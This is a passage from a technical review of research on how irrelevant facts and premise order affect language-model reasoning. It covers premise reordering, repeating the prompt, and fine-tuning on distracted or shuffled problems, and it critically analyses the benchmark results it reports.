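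LogicLM has a model translate the problem into formal logic, then passes the result to a solver. It scored 70.1% on ProofWriter and 93.2% on PrOntoQA, lower than COP on both. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the translation, which is difficult for models. COP's notation is simpler because it doesn't record whether "and" or "or" joins a rule's conditions, and leaves that to the model at the end.

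This is a reasonable defence of COP for the models of 2023, but a weak argument for having a language model do the final deduction. COP's search already depends on a correct translation of every fact and rule, and also recording "and" or "or" would be a small addition. The language model also makes errors in the final deduction that a solver wouldn't. Even with premises rebuilt from the correct proof, it failed on 28% of the five-step problems. Yan and colleagues checked 100 of COP's correct answers by hand and found invalid reasoning in 7. If a model can translate the premises reliably, a solver is the better choice for the deduction.

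### When order carries meaning

The case for reordering is stronger when text is hard to translate into logic, but reordering can also do harm there. Chen and colleagues point out that this kind of preprocessing must be designed separately for each task and doesn't carry over to new domains. COP, for example, uses different prompts for logic puzzles, prose and maths.

The linking step can also miss a connection, which causes COP to delete a needed fact. In one DI-GSM problem, 75 large jelly beans fill Grandpa up. He can eat twice as many medium beans as large ones, and three small beans equal one medium bean, so he can eat 450 small ones. COP didn't link the sentence about the 75 beans to any other sentence and dropped it, which made the problem unsolvable. Yan and colleagues found 13 failures of this kind in a set of 132 problems, or about one for every ten problems. The same mistake could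 occur on a problem that had no distractors and was already in a good order.

Sentence order can also show when things happened. If Thomas has 50 bills, loses 10 and then spends half of the rest, he has 20 left. If he spends half first and then loses 10, he has 15. A program that sorted these sentences without tracking time could change the correct answer. Chen and colleagues excluded maths problems whose sentences couldn't be safely reordered, so their results don't measure how often this would happen.

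Reordering could help when the wording makes the order of events clear. In one rewritten problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills and, after getting home, spends half of what remains. He then triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. The problem mentions only afterward that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The answer is 240 bills, but a model subtracted the 10 lost bills at the end and got 290. Mistakes about the order of events made up 45% of GPT-4-turbo's errors on problems that it had solved in their original form. Putting the events back in chronological order would probably prevent many of these errors.

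*Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026), a paper on retrieving facts in sequence, gives the example of a storm that forms, strengthens and threatens a port, which then restricts shipping. The paper argues that the restriction looks justified when the statements appear in this order but premature when they are reversed. However, each statement has a timestamp, so a careful reader would reach the same conclusion either way. Sorting the statements by time makes that conclusion easier to reach. If they had no timestamps, shuffling them would remove the evidence of the order of events.

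Sometimes no order is clearly right. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from a general statement that allows exceptions, such as "birds fly", and a specific one, such as "Tweety is a bird". The conclusion needs both premises, so neither has to come first. On the simplest type of inference, models without exemplars typically did better with the specific premise first, but with exemplars they often did better with the general one first. On another type, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

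*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises made most of the models tested significantly less likely to commit fallacies common in people. A premise order that makes inference easier can therefore also lead a model to a wrong conclusion.

### Reordering and the models of 2025 and 2026

The newest models in the COP and InfoRE experiments date from 2024, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested premise reordering on later ones. Recent work tends to use premise order to test models. For example, *LGMT* (2026) shuffles, duplicates and merges premises to check whether a model's answer stays the same.

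Sorting premises probably helps large models little, since premise order seems to affect them much less than it did in 2024. The remaining effect is hard to measure when a test also changes the premises' wording. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* rewrote some premises with the opposite relation, such as "after" for "before", and also shuffled the premises. On these problems, GPT-5 scored 90.5% under one test procedure and 82.8% under another. Both procedures made both changes, so the scores don't show how much accuracy sorting would recover.

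Recent models can also sort well when the rule is clear. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) had models put items such as US presidents in chronological order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no errors when it reasoned at length first, and GPT-5 came close. Models found it harder to select the items that met a condition before sorting them. Dates are much simpler to sort by than logical dependence, but the result suggests that choosing the right premises may be harder for these models than ordering them.

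It also seems that models don't need to convert every order into the same internal form to answer correctly. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for values such as G(F(3)). Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. At each layer, Tao averaged the model's internal activity over the prompt and computed

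SNR = (variation between the averages for different orders) / (variation between problems in the same order)

A model that ignored order would have an SNR near zero. The more accurate models had higher values, with a rank correlation of 0.86 in the easiest setting and 0.62 in the one with longer chains. The second correlation was no longer statistically significant after a correction for model size. The measure may also reflect where rules appear in the text more than any ability to follow their logic, so these results don't show that tracking order helps a model reason.

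Small open models could gain more from sorting because they are more sensitive to premise order, but they are also likely to be worse at it. With COP, Llama-2-13B solved only five more of 132 problems. A larger model could sort the premises for them, but it could usually answer the question too. Training on shuffled premises, as in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), and repeating the question in the prompt both avoid the need to find a good order.

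## Repeating the question in the prompt

The simplest form of repetition is to put the whole problem in the prompt twice and have the model answer after the second copy. This could plausibly help with both distractors and shuffled premises.

### What a second copy changes

In most language models, attention at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. When the question comes last, the model therefore processes the earlier text without access to it. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from an existing dataset: Janice has 3,300 bananas and 5 crayons. If she organises the bananas into 75 groups, how big is each group? The answer is 44, and the crayons are irrelevant.

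When the model first processes "5 crayons", it has not yet seen the question, so its internal representation of those words can't depend on the question. In a second copy of the problem, the same words come after the entire first copy, including the question. If the problem has L tokens, the model can attend to i tokens when it processes token i in the first copy, and to L + i tokens when it processes the same token in the second. The model could then represent the crayons as irrelevant before it starts to answer.

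Even with a single copy, the model writes its answer after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it, so the handicap is smaller than it sounds. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) argues that a model has to be fine-tuned on repeated text to make full use of it.

Repeating the problem makes a model less distractible only if having already read the question lowers the distractor's attention score in the second copy or changes what the model takes from it. Suppose the terms exp(s) in the attention formula add up to R for the needed facts and D for the distractor. If the second copy gets the same scores as the first, the totals become 2R and 2D, and their ratio is unchanged.

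When premises are shuffled, repetition can instead help by letting a reader who never looks back use them in the order needed. In the six-rule problem from the previous section, where A is true and the question is whether F is, such a reader gets B and C from the first copy (rules 5 and 6), D from the second (rule 3) and F from the third (rule 1). In *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that k copies contain k needed passages in every possible order, because the reader can take one passage from each copy.

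Two copies would often be too few, because the reader needs another copy whenever the next premise appears earlier in the prompt than the last one used. Twelve rules would require 6.5 copies on average in random order and twelve copies in reverse order. The proof also applies equally to every order, including the worst, so it can't show that the model will follow the best one.

### Re-reading

Xu and colleagues call their method RE2. The prompt gives the problem, then the words "Read the question again:", then the problem again, and usually ends with "Let's think step by step." By "question" they mean the whole problem, including all its facts. The table shows percentage accuracy on two sets of school maths problems, and all results use step-by-step reasoning.

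| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K with RE2 | SVAMP | SVAMP with RE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 78.3 | 81.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8 | 80.6 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 22.0 | 22.4 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 49.7 | 56.7 | 66.9 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

The main results cover maths, common sense and simple symbolic tasks such as tracking coin flips. The paper reports 112 experiments, which matches 14 datasets, two OpenAI models and four prompts (with and without RE2, and with and without a phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning). RE2 raised accuracy in 47 of the 56 comparisons between prompts with and without it. Seven of the nine drops came from GPT-3.5-Turbo without the step-by-step phrase.

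A later replication study reported average gains of 2.5 to 2.9 points. The paper's own tables show slightly smaller gains, about 2 points for the OpenAI models and 1.9 to 2.7 for the Llama models.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 80.6% when a sentence announced the second reading and 79.4% when the problem appeared twice without one. Accuracy peaked at two or three copies of the problem. With more copies, it fell, and the model became more likely to repeat the question instead of answering it. RE2 also improved results from a majority vote over ten step-by-step answers per problem, adding 1.1 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on SVAMP.

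Xu and colleagues also measured attention in Llama-2 while it wrote its answers. The share of attention on the problem rose from 32% with one copy to 40% with two, which they interpret as a stronger focus on the question. But two copies have twice as many tokens. If every token had kept the same attention score before normalization, the share would have risen further, to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.68), or about 48%. The measured share also includes attention to any irrelevant facts in the problem, so it is weak evidence about distraction.

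Averaged over the five models in the table, repeating the question gained about 2.6 points on both SVAMP and GSM8K. This is weak evidence that repetition is not especially good at helping models ignore unused facts, because SVAMP probably has more of them than GSM8K but did not gain more.

### The replication

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models*, tested RE2 and four other prompting techniques. Because many benchmark questions are faulty, they picked 150 sound ones by hand from each of five benchmarks. RE2 significantly improved the accuracy of Llama 3-8B and Llama 3-70B. It had no significant effect on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3 Opus, where the largest gain was 2%.

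This is weaker evidence against RE2 than it seems, because Vaugrante and colleagues appear to have treated the runs with and without RE2 as separate samples. For a model that scores about 85%, the difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a real gain of 2.7 points would be significant only about 30% of the time. A paired test, which looks only at the questions whose result changed, would have been more sensitive. They also criticise the original study for using only 112 tasks, but 112 is the number of experiments, and the datasets contain about 14,000 questions.

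Still, both studies tested GPT-3.5, and the replication found no clear benefit for it. The Llama 3 gains could partly reflect a general sensitivity to wording. In the same study, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered Llama 3-70B's accuracy on one benchmark by 11 points.

### Repeating the entire prompt

The strongest evidence for repetition comes from *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025). These Google researchers sent the entire prompt twice, with nothing in between, to seven models: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3.

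Five of the seven benchmarks were standard tests of science, maths and general knowledge. Three of those five were multiple-choice, and the researchers ran them both with the question first and with the answer options first, which made ten comparisons per model. They counted a difference as a win or a loss when a paired significance test gave p < 0.1. When they told the models not to reason, repetition won 47 of the 70 comparisons and lost none. Chance alone would produce about 3.5 wins and as many losses.

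The gains fit the explanation based on left-to-right attention. Repetition helped more when the options came first, because the model then processed the options before the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops brought no improvement, so the gains don't come from the extra computation.

The largest gains came on two tasks that the researchers designed to show the method's usefulness. In one, the model must give the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. In the other, the model must find the name between two given names. Three copies often worked much better than two on these tasks.

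Repetition didn't lengthen the answers, and it usually didn't delay them either, because a model processes prompt tokens in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time. Only the two Claude models took longer, on very long prompts.

The benefit mostly disappeared when the models were told to think step by step. Repetition then helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. This may be compatible with the two-point gains that Xu and colleagues found, since many gains of that size would not be statistically significant on a single benchmark.

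Leviathan and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes repetition redundant because it often begins by restating the prompt. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that recent reasoning models copy a lot from the prompt. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, between 20% and 44% of the 3-grams (runs of three consecutive words or tokens) in their reasoning also appeared in the prompt. At 64,000 tokens, the figure for Qwen-3.5-Plus was 71%. A model that restates the prompt in its reasoning can leave out the distractor, which a mechanical second copy would include.

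Repetition can also lower accuracy. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 68.5%, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. They also point out that a second copy of the prompt quadruples the attention computation needed to read it, which matters most when the prompt is long.

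Repeating only the final question seems to have no effect on accuracy. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models a passage followed by one, three or five copies of a question about it, and found no significant change in any setting. These extra copies come after the passage, so they can't affect how the model represents it. They also put the question both before and after the passage, so that the model could use the question when processing every word of the passage, but this did no better. On one of the three datasets, accuracy was already close to 100%, leaving little room for improvement.

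### Repeating the distractor too

Xu, Vaugrante, Leviathan, Shaier and their colleagues all measured accuracy on ordinary questions. None of them added distractors or shuffled premises to test whether repetition reduces the resulting loss of accuracy. A few of their questions contain irrelevant facts, such as Janice's crayons, and reading passages always contain facts that the question doesn't need, but they didn't compare accuracy with and without the irrelevant text.

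As with the majority vote, a general gain in accuracy doesn't show that a model has become less distractible. An experiment needs to measure accuracy on both clean and distracted problems, with one copy of the question and with two.

Yu, Kim and colleagues ran the closest test. They tried repetition on questions that require combining several documents, with irrelevant documents mixed in and no guarantee of a helpful order. The table gives F1 scores for one, two and three copies. F1 here measures word overlap with the reference answer.

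| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, linking and comparing | 34.9 → 65.1 → 68.2 | 61.0 → 67.0 → 68.8 |
| MuSiQue, two documents | 32.1 → 39.1 → 43.6 | 45.3 → 52.5 → 52.7 |
| MuSiQue, four documents | 27.1 → 34.1 → 36.1 | 40.0 → 42.5 → 42.9 |
| HotpotQA, comparing only | 49.3 → 46.9 → 50.5 | 66.9 → 64.7 → 66.5 |

Repetition therefore helps when distractors are present, sometimes a lot, but much of the gain seems to come from linking documents. Comparison questions need facts from two documents but in no particular order. On these questions, repetition lowered scores for four of the five models tested on HotpotQA, though it raised scores by 2 to 6 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. The HotpotQA questions also came with irrelevant documents, so if repetition generally helped models ignore them, scores should have risen. The paper reports no scores for repetition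 with the irrelevant documents removed, so it is unknown how much of the loss from distractors repetition recovers.

The gains also held up in a setting closer to real use, where a search system supplied up to 100 documents. Llama's F1 score on MuSiQue questions that need two documents rose from 12.9 to 17.0.

To test whether order explains the gains, Yu, Kim and colleagues put five documents in all 120 possible orders and ranked the orders by how probable the correct answer was. The worst orders gained most from repetition, and the best ones lost a little for Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. This would be expected if repetition repairs a bad order, but regression to the mean could also produce it. Some orders rank last partly by chance, and almost any change to the prompt would tend to bring them back towards the average. Ranking the orders on one wording of the question and measuring the gain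 on another would help to rule this out.

Their synthetic task combines both problems. The prompt describes ten lists of three numbers with statements such as "In the list 0, 381 is positioned immediately before 512", and asks for the first number of the list that contains a given last number. Only two of the twenty statements matter, and the model has to use them in reverse order. Accuracy was between 0% and 60% with one copy, and repetition raised it by 30 to 70 percentage points, depending on the model.

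With Qwen2.5-7B, however, accuracy rose and then fell as the researchers added copies. Distractors seem to have caused the fall, which was smaller when the prompt described fewer irrelevant lists and disappeared when there were none. This is the clearest sign that repeating a distractor can reduce accuracy, though it concerns many copies rather than two.

Repeating only part of the prompt could avoid this if the repeated part left out the distractor. Widjaja and colleagues propose appending the 15% of tokens that the model found hardest to predict, after an instruction to pay attention to them. On ordinary benchmarks, this kept most of the benefit of full repetition. But an irrelevant sentence is often hard to predict, so the method may repeat the distractor. For example, one of the templates that Shi and colleagues used for GSM-IC states how many tomatoes someone bought. In a problem about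 a bank balance, the tomatoes and their number could easily be among the selected tokens.

Repeating a prompt may be particularly risky when it contains a distractor that proposes an answer. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) describes cases where repeating an assertion in the prompt changed a model's answer, although the effect varied considerably between models. If a user mistakenly guesses that Johnny Depp plays in Dogstar, the repeated prompt would contain that guess twice, and the second copy could make the model more likely to agree.

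## Fine-tuning on problems with added distractors or shuffled premises

Most of the remedies so far change the prompt or need extra model calls, so they add work to every question. Fine-tuning changes the model once, after which it can answer from an ordinary prompt. The simplest version adds distractors to training problems and trains the model to give the original answers.

The main worry is what the model learns from this. It might learn to work out which facts a question depends on, or it might only learn to recognise the kind of sentence that the researchers added. If every distractor in training gave someone's shoe size, a model that skipped sentences about shoes would do well on similar tests and still subtract Oliver's small kiwis. Telling the two apart takes a test whose distractors come from a different source than those in training, and few of the experiments below include one.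 They also trained only models with up to 13 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models. (Later sections cover training against tasks planted in the prompt, and training on a dataset called NoisyInstruct.)

### Distractors with their own units

*Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduces PROBLEMATHIC, a dataset built from existing school maths problems. Its training set has 1,313 problems that take one operation and 613 that take more. A language model wrote the distractors under three rules: an added quantity could not be related to an existing quantity, it could not share a unit with one, and the new text could not give further numbers for existing quantities. In one of the resulting problems, a pet shop has 600 bags of dog food weighing 50 kg and 327 bags of cat food, which bring the total weight to 100 kg.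 The question is how many more bags of dog food than cat food there are, so the weights are irrelevant and the answer is 273.

GPT-4 wrote the training solutions. When a problem contains a distractor, the solution identifies the irrelevant information and lists the relevant quantities before the arithmetic.

The paper's two headline figures use different units. Nine large models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored about 26% lower, in relative terms, on problems with distractors. Their scores in the paper average 77% on clean problems and 56% on those with distractors, a drop of 21 points, or 28% in relative terms. The 8% gain from fine-tuning is in accuracy points and comes from three smaller models, so it does not mean that fine-tuning recovered 8 of 26 lost points.

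In the table, each cell gives accuracy in percent after training on clean problems, then after training on distracted ones.

| Test problems | Model | Clean input | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Llama-2-7B | 56.3 → 60.0 | 42.6 → 50.8 |
| One operation | Mistral-7B | 42.5 → 41.3 | 36.1 → 50.8 |
| One operation | Llama-2-13B | 72.5 → 68.8 | 62.3 → 60.7 |
| More than one | Llama-2-7B | 26.9 → 28.7 | 22.0 → 28.4 |
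| More than one | Mistral-7B | 30.6 → 25.7 | 22.9 → 27.6 |
| More than one | Llama-2-13B | 20.4 → 28.7 | 19.3 → 29.4 |

Training on distractors raised average accuracy on distracted problems by 7.1 points, both for one-operation problems and for longer ones. The paper gives an average of 8.2 for the one-operation problems, which matches the gain of Llama-2-7B alone. Accuracy on clean problems fell by 0.4 points for one-operation problems and rose by 1.8 for longer ones. By these averages, the training recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to distractors on one-operation problems, and the gain on longer problems exceeded the loss.

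These shares are rough. The one-operation scores are consistent with a test set of 61 distracted problems and 80 clean ones, and a score near 50% on 61 problems has a standard error of about 6 points. Because the two sets differ in size, their problems can't all be paired one to one, so part of the gap in scores may not be due to distractors.

It is also unclear whether seeing distractors caused the gain. The researchers trained a third version of each model on clean and distracted problems together. Although this version had seen the same distractors as the one that improved, it beat the version trained only on clean problems by just 1.8 points on distracted problems in the one-operation set, and by 0.1 points in the other. The benefit may come from always starting a solution by sorting the quantities into relevant and irrelevant ones, and mixed training may have made this step optional.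 Adding the same step to the solutions of clean problems would be a good control.

The rule about units offers the model a shortcut, which is to ignore any number whose unit appears nowhere else in the problem. The researchers wrote their test distractors by hand, and some of these break the rule. In one problem, Victor uses 0.625 of a scoop of brown sugar and 0.25 of a scoop of white sugar for brownies, and the distractor says how many scoops of each he used for cookies. Of the 120 test problems that the paper sorts by type, 18 have distractors like this. Separate scores on them would help show whether the models had learned only the shortcut, but the paper doesn't report any. (The example itself is a poor test. It asks how much more brown sugar Victor used for brownies, which now sounds like a comparison with the cookies.)

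Some of the training problems were faulty too. Two of the researchers graded 310 generated problems, a tenth of the total. In 6% of them the added text changed the answer, and in 18% it gave away a result that the solver was supposed to calculate. They removed the worst of these, but similar ones probably remain among the ungraded problems.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, argue that distractors of this kind are too easy to spot. They cite GSM-8K-Adv, a version of GSM8K that Anantheswaran and colleagues made by the same method. In one of its problems, the question is how many cats are left in a pet shop, and the distractor is a rise in humidity from 50% to 70%, which a model could learn to ignore because humidity never matters.

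Their own method has GPT-3.5-turbo write a distractor, then critique and revise it over several rounds. In a typical problem, Albert eats only large and small pizzas, and the distractor says that a medium pizza has 12 slices. Llama-2-7B lost 22 points on these problems and 6 on GSM-8K-Adv. The paper describes no human check of the answers, so faulty problems may account for some of that difference. The model's score of 62% on GSM8K without distractors is also hard to explain, since Anantheswaran and colleagues measured at most 39% for Llama-2-70B, which is ten times larger. Still, the distractor about the medium pizza is much more like the one about small kiwis than the one about humidity is. Neither paper tests whether a model fine-tuned on PROBLEMATHIC would ignore the medium pizza.

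### Puzzles in which the wording gives nothing away

A synthetic dataset can remove cues such as unusual units. Yang, Huang and colleagues generated the puzzles in their dataset, GSM-DC, from graphs. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means the second quantity depends on the first. The graphs have no loops, so a program can list each quantity after the ones it depends on.

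In one puzzle, the task is to find how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, so it has 4. The Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets, which makes 16. The puzzles use arithmetic modulo 5, so the answer is 1.

The program then adds distractors. Arrows may lead from a needed quantity to a distractor but never the reverse, so the answer can't depend on a distractor. Here one distractor is the number of Seafood Supermarkets, which is the sum of the other three quantities. Another is the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which is unconnected to the rest. Finally, the program turns each dependency into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

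In GSM-DC, needed facts and distractors use the same sentence patterns and vocabulary, so a model can't separate them by wording. It has to work back from the question through the dependencies. Within its artificial world, GSM-DC therefore tests relevance much better than PROBLEMATHIC does.

The researchers graded the distraction in each puzzle as light, medium, or hard by the number of distractors, not by how misleading they were. A two-step puzzle is light with up to two distractors, medium with three or four, and hard with five or more. Longer puzzles have room for fewer distractors because each graph has a maximum size. Light puzzles with 11 or more steps have none, and hard puzzles with 16 or more steps may have only two.

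A program scores each solution on step accuracy and path accuracy. Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities the solution has already defined. Path accuracy requires the solution to use all the needed quantities and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong. In one solution, GPT-4o-mini used the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4, so the solution passed on path accuracy and failed on step accuracy.

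The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 puzzles of 2 to 15 steps. Updating all the model's weights produced more robust models than LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They then trained separate versions on clean, light, medium, hard and mixed puzzles, and tested them on puzzles of up to 22 steps. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

| Training puzzles | Distracted, 2–15 steps | Clean, 2–15 steps | Distracted, 16–22 steps | Clean, 16–22 steps |
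|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

On puzzles of up to 15 steps, training on hard puzzles recovered 91% of the accuracy that the clean-trained model lost to distractors, with no loss on clean puzzles. The hard-trained model's accuracy also fell the least as the number of distractors increased. It was 2.1 points lower on hard puzzles than on light ones, compared with 6.6 points lower for the light-trained model.

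Distractors seem to cause errors in arithmetic as well as in the choice of facts. On distracted puzzles, the model trained on clean puzzles found the right path 41.3% of the time but got every step right only 35.9% of the time. The model trained on mixed puzzles found the right path 74.7% of the time and got every step right 73.2% of the time.

Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that training with strong distractors helps both inside and outside the training distribution. The claim about performance inside the distribution looks solid. The puzzles outside it differ only in having longer chains, with distractors from the same generator, and the benefit may not extend to much longer chains. The paper breaks down results by length for the model trained on mixed puzzles, which solved 33.3% of puzzles with distractors at 16 steps, against 22.0% for the clean-trained model. From 17 to 22 steps,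 the averages were 12.4% and 11.7%.

The light-trained model scored about 15 points lower than the clean-trained model on clean puzzles, which is also puzzling, since its longer training puzzles contained no distractors. The paper doesn't explain this or mention repeating any of the training runs, so some of the differences between levels may be due to chance.

GSM-DC does not test models on ordinary maths problems. Its problems state every dependency outright, whereas Oliver's problem does not state that small kiwis still count as kiwis. A model could become excellent at tracing stated dependencies and still lack the common sense to ignore the clause about the kiwis' size.

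### Scoring each step during a search

Even the hard-trained model solved fewer than one in five of the long puzzles with distractors, so the researchers added a search at inference time that uses a second model, a process reward model, to score partial solutions. To train the scorer, they had a fine-tuned model write solutions and used a program to find the first mistake in each. They labeled the steps before that mistake correct and the rest wrong. Using a distractor counted as a mistake, as did an arithmetic error.

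During the search, the main model generates several versions of the next step. The scorer keeps the best ones, and the main model continues from each until a solution is complete. In the paper's illustration, the scorer keeps two of four candidates at each step.

With the search, the hard-trained model's accuracy on long distracted puzzles rose from 18.6% to 24.2%. The medium-trained model gained the most, 6.3 points. On puzzles of up to 15 steps, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 4.3 points. The clean-trained model gained the least there, although it had the most accuracy to recover, presumably because it rarely proposes the right step and the scorer can only choose among the proposed steps.

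The paper doesn't report the search's effect on clean puzzles, so the gains could come from fewer mistakes in general. It also doesn't compare the search with a majority vote that generates the same amount of text. Since the scorer was trained using a program with access to the correct path, the method would be harder to apply to problems without such a program.

### Having the model mark the distractors

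In GSM-DC, researchers give the model only the sentences, not the graph. Al Nazi and colleagues had the model write the graph. Their system, DAGGER, produces a list of nodes instead of a chain of thought. Each node holds either a number from the problem or an operation on other nodes, plus a flag showing whether it is a distractor. A program starts at the node for the final answer, works back through the nodes it depends on, and does the arithmetic.

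In one of the Bangla test problems, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and wants to put the rest into bags of 2. The problem also mentions 50 lollipops in a shop, 18 that belong to her sister and a friend who eats 3 a day. With an ordinary chain of thought, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 added the shop's and the sister's lollipops to Jean's and answered 48 bags. DAGGER flagged the 50, the 18 and the 3 as distractors and correctly answered 14.

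Judging by the published algorithm, the program never reads the flags. A number affects the answer only if the final node depends on it. The flags can still help because the model writes them as it goes, so it has to label a number as relevant or not before it builds the later nodes.

The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 3 on 3,000 problems with graphs by GPT-4.1, keeping only graphs that ran and gave the right answer. They then applied GRPO to another 3,000 problems, with eight sampled graphs for each. The reward for a graph g on a problem with answer y was

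R(g, y) = 0.5 F + 0.5 E + C

where F is 1 if the graph has a valid format and at least three nodes, E is 1 if it runs, and C is 1 if its result equals y. Each is otherwise 0. Nothing in the reward depends on the flags.

DAGGER's fine-tuning problems had no added distractors. They already contained an average of 0.21, compared with about 2.7 in the distracted test problems. DAGGER therefore can't have learned the pattern behind the test distractors, a possibility this experiment rules out more clearly than the others here. Some of the test distractors describe events that don't end up happening. In one problem, a friend wants to buy three dozen eggs from Lloyd but doesn't, and Gemma with a chain of thought still subtracted $6 from Lloyd's earnings.

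The table gives the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two sets of school maths problems, MGSM and MSVAMP, in their Bangla versions.

| Method | MGSM, clean | MGSM, distracted | Loss | MSVAMP, clean | MSVAMP, distracted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 76.8 | 54.3 | 22.5 | 72.3 | 48.7 | 23.6 |
| Graph, no training | 60.4 | 47.7 | 12.7 | 74.2 | 61.1 | 13.1 |
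| Graph, fine-tuned | 70.0 | 56.8 | 13.2 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 11.4 |
| Graph, fine-tuned, then GRPO | 78.4 | 64.0 | 14.4 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 12.0 |

The full method recovered 43% of the accuracy that chain of thought lost to distractors on MGSM and 77% on MSVAMP, and it also did better on clean problems. But training did little to make the model less distractible. The loss to distractors fell from about 23 points to 13 when the untrained model switched to writing graphs. Fine-tuning and GRPO then raised accuracy by similar amounts on clean problems and problems with distractors. On MGSM, they mainly made up for the 16 points of clean accuracy that the untrained model lost by switching to graphs.

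The flags account for part of the benefit. The same model fine-tuned on graphs without flags scored 60.4% instead of 65.4% on distracted MSVAMP problems, while its accuracy on clean problems barely changed. Leaving the arithmetic to a program is not enough by itself. GPT-4.1, given exemplars but no further training, scored 49.6% on the distracted MSVAMP problems when it wrote ordinary programs, 63.2% with a chain of thought and 65.2% with DAGGER's graphs. The graphs' advantage over a chain of thought was much smaller for GPT-4.1 than for Gemma.

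Small models benefit less. After both stages of training, distractors still lowered the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by 23 to 27 points. The larger trained model generated an average of 359 tokens per problem, while Qwen 3-8B, a model that reasons at length, generated 3,128 and was only two points more accurate over all four test sets. The method's main restriction is that the problem must reduce to a graph of arithmetic operations, which excludes proofs, most algebra and nearly all questions about documents.

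### Distracting passages from a search system

In retrieval-based question answering, a search system supplies the passages, and the most misleading irrelevant ones tend to rank near the top. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, tell a model to decline if a passage p doesn't answer a question q, and define the passage's distracting effect as 1 − P(decline | q, p). They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. Half the prompts had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half had only distracting ones. Some distracting passages came from search, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others, including some that mention a wrong answer only to deny it. Compared with training on ordinary search results, training on this mix raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 7 points on each of two question sets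 it had not trained on. The 8-billion-parameter model gained between 3.6 and 11 points when no passage contained the answer, but lost up to 3.9 when one did. This pattern suggests that the larger model learned not only to distinguish relevant passages from distracting ones, but also partly to rely on its memory over the passages, which half the training prompts rewarded.

### Which premises and steps can change places

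Training data with shuffled premises are easier to make than data with distractors, and a random order leaves no template for the model to learn. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* used about 1,000 training problems from each of three logic datasets (FOLIO, RuleTaker and LogicNLI) and added a copy of each problem with the premises in random order and the same answer. Shuffling preserves the answer when the premises are independent statements, but it can change the answer in a story like Thomas's, where the order of events matters.

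They also shuffled the steps of solutions, which takes more care because a step may need the result of an earlier one. GPT-4o-mini wrote a solution to each problem and then listed the premises and earlier steps that each step used. These lists define a dependency graph. In the six-rule problem, where A is true and the question is whether F is, a solution has four steps:

1. B follows from A.
2. D follows from B.
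3. C follows from B.
4. F follows from D and C.

The graph has arrows from step 1 to steps 2 and 3, and from both of those to step 4. A program builds a valid order by repeatedly adding any remaining step whose prerequisites are already in its list. It must start with step 1 and end with step 4, but it can add steps 2 and 3 in either order.

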